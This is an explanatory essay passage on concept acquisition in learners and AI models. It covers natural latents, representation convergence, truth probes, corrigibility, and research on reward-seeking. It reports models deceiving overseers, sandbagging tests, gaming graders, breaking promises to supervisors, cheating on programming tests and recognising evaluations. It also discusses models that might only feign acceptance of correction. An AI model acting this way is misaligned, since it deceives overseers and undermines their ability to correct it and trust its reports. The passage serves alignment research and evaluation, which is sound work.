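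Wentworth and Lorell prove that latent variables of this kind carry over from one learner to another. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the gas, and each uses a latent variable that meets the mediation condition. If Alice's also meets the redundancy condition, then Bob's must contain enough information to work hers out. Bob's variable has to account for everything the two portions have in common, including temperature, which both reveal. Bob may use the average energy of the molecules instead, but we can convert that to temperature. The guarantee holds only for natural latents, because Bob could use the complete state of either portion as his variable, and then we could work out Alice's from his only if that portion revealed it. The result also holds approximately when the conditions do.

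The redundancy condition is close to Mill's question about single instances. If each bag holds marbles of a single colour, that colour is a natural latent over the bag's marbles, because any marble reveals it. If the bags are mixed, the proportions of colours in a bag still meet the mediation condition, but no single marble reveals them. A large handful would reveal them well enough, so the proportions are approximately a natural latent over large handfuls.

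However, the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions. If two people have seen the same green emeralds, but one projects "green" and the other "grue", they disagree about emeralds first examined after *t*, so the theorem does not apply to them. The theorem shows that learners who make the same predictions can translate some of each other's concepts, but it does not show that the same experience will lead learners to make the same predictions.

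Learners must also divide the world into the same parts. In a small test, Wentworth and Lorell ran a standard clustering program twice on measurements of about 150 irises, from different starting points. Uncertainty about a flower's cluster label in one run was about 1.57 bits, and knowing its label from the other run reduced this to 0.22 bits. The runs found nearly the same clusters, but both used the same four measurements. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* acknowledges that a full theory would have to explain why two learners choose the same features. Wentworth is willing to assume that learners will at least agree about what is near what in space and time. That is plausible, but people who agree about when and where each emerald turned up can still group the emeralds differently.

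Many everyday concepts also fail the strict redundancy condition. No one can tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, and a three-legged dog is misleading about how many legs dogs have.

### Do people's concepts come from the world alone?

Adults can learn words from a few examples, but saying the same of children somewhat overstates their ability. Children were much less ready than adults to extend the made-up word "fep" from one dog to dogs of other breeds. They keep correcting their first guesses for years, often with help from adults.

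An experiment at Northwestern University gives some direct evidence about whether learners find the patterns before they hear a word. Two-year-olds saw six objects from a category that was new to them. Those who heard a name for all six learned the category, those who heard a name for only the first two did just as well, and those who heard no name failed. So children can learn from objects that nobody names, as the argument requires, but in this experiment they needed a word to start them off. This is not a strong objection for familiar animals, because a child who has lived with dogs for two years has had much more time to notice a pattern.

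Whether other learners find the same patterns depends on their senses and goals. Many birds have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, so two flowers that look the same colour to us may look different to a bird. Weeds have little in common except that gardeners don't want them, so a learner who had studied every plant but knew nothing about gardens would have no reason to group them.

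Language models do acquire "weed", because they learn from text that gardeners wrote. This helps anyone who wants models to have human concepts, but it weakens the evidence for the argument. Wentworth and Lorell point out that researchers find many human concepts inside neural networks. If the networks got those concepts from our descriptions, their agreement with us does not show that they would have formed the same concepts without them. Image networks, which depend less on our descriptions, have agreed with us less. ResNet-50 relied on texture where people relied on shape, and other networks successfully used patterns in photographs that people could not see.

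Models may also have concepts that we lack. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that human languages are not rich enough to describe what goes on inside models, and that we need to coin new words for it. Even if a model had all our concepts, the extra ones would make it harder to pick ours out with a few labels, because more concepts could fit the same labels.

### Do different models converge?

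In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are like shadows of an underlying reality.

To test it, Huh and colleagues gave about a thousand pictures to image networks and the pictures' captions to language models. For each item, they listed its ten nearest neighbours in each model's representation and counted how many appeared on both lists. Chance would produce an overlap of about 1%. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with a good image network, but the highest overlap was about 16%, or fewer than two of the ten neighbours on average. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

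Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can look more alike than they are. Longer lists of numbers tend to get higher similarity scores by chance. Researchers also often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of another. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 possible pairs, so the best pair will look good partly through luck. Correcting for both removed most of the evidence that the overall arrangement of points becomes more alike, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are close to which, and called this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

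*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that different models represent the same items as neighbours, but the distances between items differ from model to model. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers could itself remove a real trend, so the stronger hypothesis remains open.

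Models can also agree for reasons other than a shared reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights and found that untrained ones, whose weights were still random, were more alike than trained ones. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the models' common design. Trained models agreed mostly in how they processed their input, much less in how they got from there to an answer, and they agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that convergence would not show that the models represent one underlying reality. A representation that responds to every fox and to a few fox-like dogs might mean "fox" or "fox or fox-like dog", and finding the same responses in a second model would not settle which.

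Agreement between models about which things are neighbours is still useful for learning from few examples. When a network labels new photographs by comparing them with one photograph of a coati, the labels depend on which photographs are close to it. Two models with the same neighbours will tend to extend a label to the same nearby things, though they may disagree about how far to extend it. Concepts such as "coati" are therefore good candidates for reliable acquisition, at least in the sense that a few labels pick them out. Concepts whose members are not obviously alike are harder to acquire reliably.

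### Truth

True statements do not look alike, but keeping track of what is true can help a model predict text well. To test whether models represent truth, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's representation of a statement as input. The simplest probes multiply each number in the representation by a weight, add up the results and classify the statement as true if the total is high enough.

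In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects, such as cities and animals, then tested them on a subject left out of the training. The probes were right between 71% and 83% of the time, depending on the language model. Apparently a probe can learn about truth in general from statements about a few subjects.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2024) tested such probes on similar statements that contained the word "not". Many did no better than guessing, and some did worse. The probes had apparently learned something that matched truth only in their training statements. This table shows how easily that can happen. If the training statements are like the first two, all three features fit the labels.

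| Statement | True? | Commonly believed? | Do the names usually go together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bats are blind | No | Yes | Yes |

A probe that had learned which words go together would get the third statement wrong. Training it on negated statements as well would correct this, and Lennart Bürger and colleagues trained probes this way in 2024. They found one direction in the models' representations that tracks truth in both affirmative and negated statements, and another whose relation to truth reverses when a statement is negated. A probe that used both directions was right about 94% of the time. But adding more negated statements about Paris won't separate truth from common belief. Only statements about common misconceptions, like the one about bats, can do that, and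 we can include only the misconceptions we know about.

Other researchers tried to find truth without any labels. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A probe assigns a probability of being true to each version, *p* and *q*. If it tracks truth, the two should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. The method therefore looks for a probe that makes this sum as small as possible:

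(*p* + *q* − 1)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2023 that features unrelated to truth can score equally well. Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana". A probe that gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 for those questions, and does the opposite for the rest, gets a perfect score. So does a probe based on any other way of dividing the questions in two. When the researchers added irrelevant words to texts, the method often picked out those words instead of the correct answers. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it often picked out her opinion.

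Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question, and accept that tracking truth could help a model predict text. They object that we can't tell from a probe's success on a set of labels which of many correlated features it has found. Goodman raised the same problem with "green" and "grue". Here the competing concepts are "true" and "commonly believed", and "commonly believed" is a far more natural concept than "grue".

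Later probes have done better. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one on simple pairs of honest and dishonest answers, then tried it on a model that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. They still thought this was not good enough to rely on as a defence. Later that year, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues tried several lie detectors on *Liars' Bench*, a collection of more than 72,000 lies and honest answers from four models. The detectors consistently missed some sorts of lie, especially where nobody could tell from the transcript alone whether the model was lying.

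These two studies are about honesty, which differs from truth because a model can sincerely repeat a mistake. Overall, the evidence suggests that models represent something close to truth for plain factual statements, and that a varied set of labels can pick it out fairly well. We have little reason to trust a probe where people themselves are mistaken or unsure, which is where a truth detector would be most useful.

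### Values, helpfulness and corrigibility

People can agree to label "Paris is in Japan" as false, but they often disagree about whether an answer was helpful or an action was fair. Developers still hope that a limited number of examples will teach models such concepts, including corrigibility, which means accepting correction from the people responsible for the system.

In the 2020 post "Alignment by Default", Wentworth suggested that human values might be among the patterns a system finds just by learning to predict the world. Developers would then only need to point to them. The researcher Paul Christiano had argued in 2017 that a corrigible AI, one that wants to help its developers stay in control, will also want to help them find and repair its faults. A system that starts out corrigible enough should therefore become more so, and developers don't have to get corrigibility exactly right.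 This would make corrigibility rather like one of Boyd's property clusters, in which a mechanism keeps the properties together.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, disagrees about both. In 2009 he argued that human values have many separate parts and that losing one could ruin the result. For example, a mind that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might design a future that repeats one excellent experience forever. If these parts have no common cause, examples of some will not reveal the others. He also holds that corrigibility conflicts with pursuing goals, because a system that lets people switch it off usually fails to achieve its goal. Examples of a weak system accepting correction would then be poor evidence that a stronger one will.

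Both sides can accept that a capable model can *represent* what people value. They disagree about whether training can make the model act on that concept instead of a similar one. The best evidence for optimism is *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. They devoted 5% of the training to conversations in which the model was rewarded for fifteen good traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility. A comparison model had the same amount of training without these conversations.

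The model with the special training did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and good conduct, and the average improvement across all 53 was about nine percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In another version, the special conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating at programming tasks, so it could not have learned only a narrow rule about medical advice.

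It is unclear whether good conduct is a kind. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared many OpenAI models on a range of tests, and the correlation between one test and another averaged only 0.107. That is higher than chance would produce, but a model's result on one test is still a poor guide to its result on another. Corrigibility remained one of the weaker traits in recent models. It was also among the fifteen traits the researchers trained, so the study does not show whether a model would acquire it from examples of honesty or fairness.

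The result may also depend on details that OpenAI has not published. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main findings with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with others. They suspect their training conversations were not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

### What people want and what the grader rewards

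Whenever the grader rewards good conduct during training, the examples fit both "do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader rewards", so a model that learned either rule would get the same scores. Researchers call a model that follows the second rule a reward-seeker.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two rules. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, before any safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents such as news articles and academic papers. One copy was trained on documents in which graders reward finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which then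 turned out to be necessary for finishing its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had read that graders reward finishing | Broke the promise when it had read that graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two copies are needed because a single change of belief would be ambiguous. A model that reads that graders like a certain style of code might adopt that style because it infers that users like it too. That explanation fails when the documents say that users or developers want the opposite. On questions of coding style, the later versions also sided with the grader more often, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

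The researchers checked the method on models whose aims they knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes three models they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. It also gave a gap of 86 points for a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, compared with 33 for the original model.

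These were unfinished versions of a model from 2025, so the figures don't measure how often released models seek reward. The trend also varied from test to test. But the comparison within one training run is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen the wrong rule while scores keep improving. For example, a late version asked for a random odd number answered 4 when the prompt included a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

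To see why a trait like this might spread, suppose a fifth of a model's answers take account of the grader. These receive an average reward of 0.8 and the others receive 0.6, so the overall average is 0.64. If training makes each type of answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share that takes account of the grader rises from 0.20 to 0.20 × 0.8 ÷ 0.64 = 0.25. This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the equation closely tracked the spread of traits in small language models, even though the traits earned no reward themselves and tended to accompany good answers. A trait that never appears in the model's answers cannot spread this way.

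Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a framework for measuring these pressures. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see why, suppose (with invented numbers) that training has 1,000 rounds, split evenly among 100 types of task, and that each successful use of a strategy multiplies its odds by 1.01. The odds of a trick that works on only one type grow by a factor of about 1.1. The odds of a strategy that works on all of them grow by a factor of about 21,000, so it can become dominant even if it was very rare at the start.

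This complicates the usual advice to train on more varied examples. Variety removes shortcuts that work in only one setting, but "do what the developers intend" and "do what the grader rewards" both work in every setting, so variety alone doesn't favor either. Wherever the grader makes mistakes, reward-seeking scores higher. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

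### Signs that a model has acquired a concept

Researchers can look for several signs that a model has acquired the concept they had in mind, but each sign can also appear when the model has not acquired it.

| Sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Models of different designs group the same things together | They may have learned from the same human text and pictures |
| A probe works on kinds of statement that it was not trained on | A related feature, such as common belief, may fit the new statements too |
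| Changing the representation changes the model's behaviour as expected | The change may affect several related concepts at once |
| The model does well on many unrelated tests | It may have learned what graders reward |
| The model gives the right reasons for its actions | It may act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it |
| The model follows the intended concept when a rival would lead it to act differently | Researchers can test only the rivals they have thought of |

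The last sign is the most informative, because it comes from cases where the two concepts give different answers, such as an emerald examined after *t*. But a model may notice that someone has set up such a case deliberately. Højmark and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between a user and a grader as a test, and submitting the code the user would prefer. They planted beliefs through fine-tuning partly to avoid this problem.

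Such cases are also much easier to find for some concepts than for others. To separate truth from common belief, researchers can use a list of popular misconceptions. To separate helpfulness from the appearance of helpfulness, they need tasks where they can tell a good answer from one that only looks good, and such tasks become harder to find as models take on work that people struggle to check. Cases that test corrigibility are even harder to find. A model that accepts correction and one that only goes along with it for now would behave differently if they could refuse and get away with it, but developers can't safely test a powerful model by giving it that opportunity.
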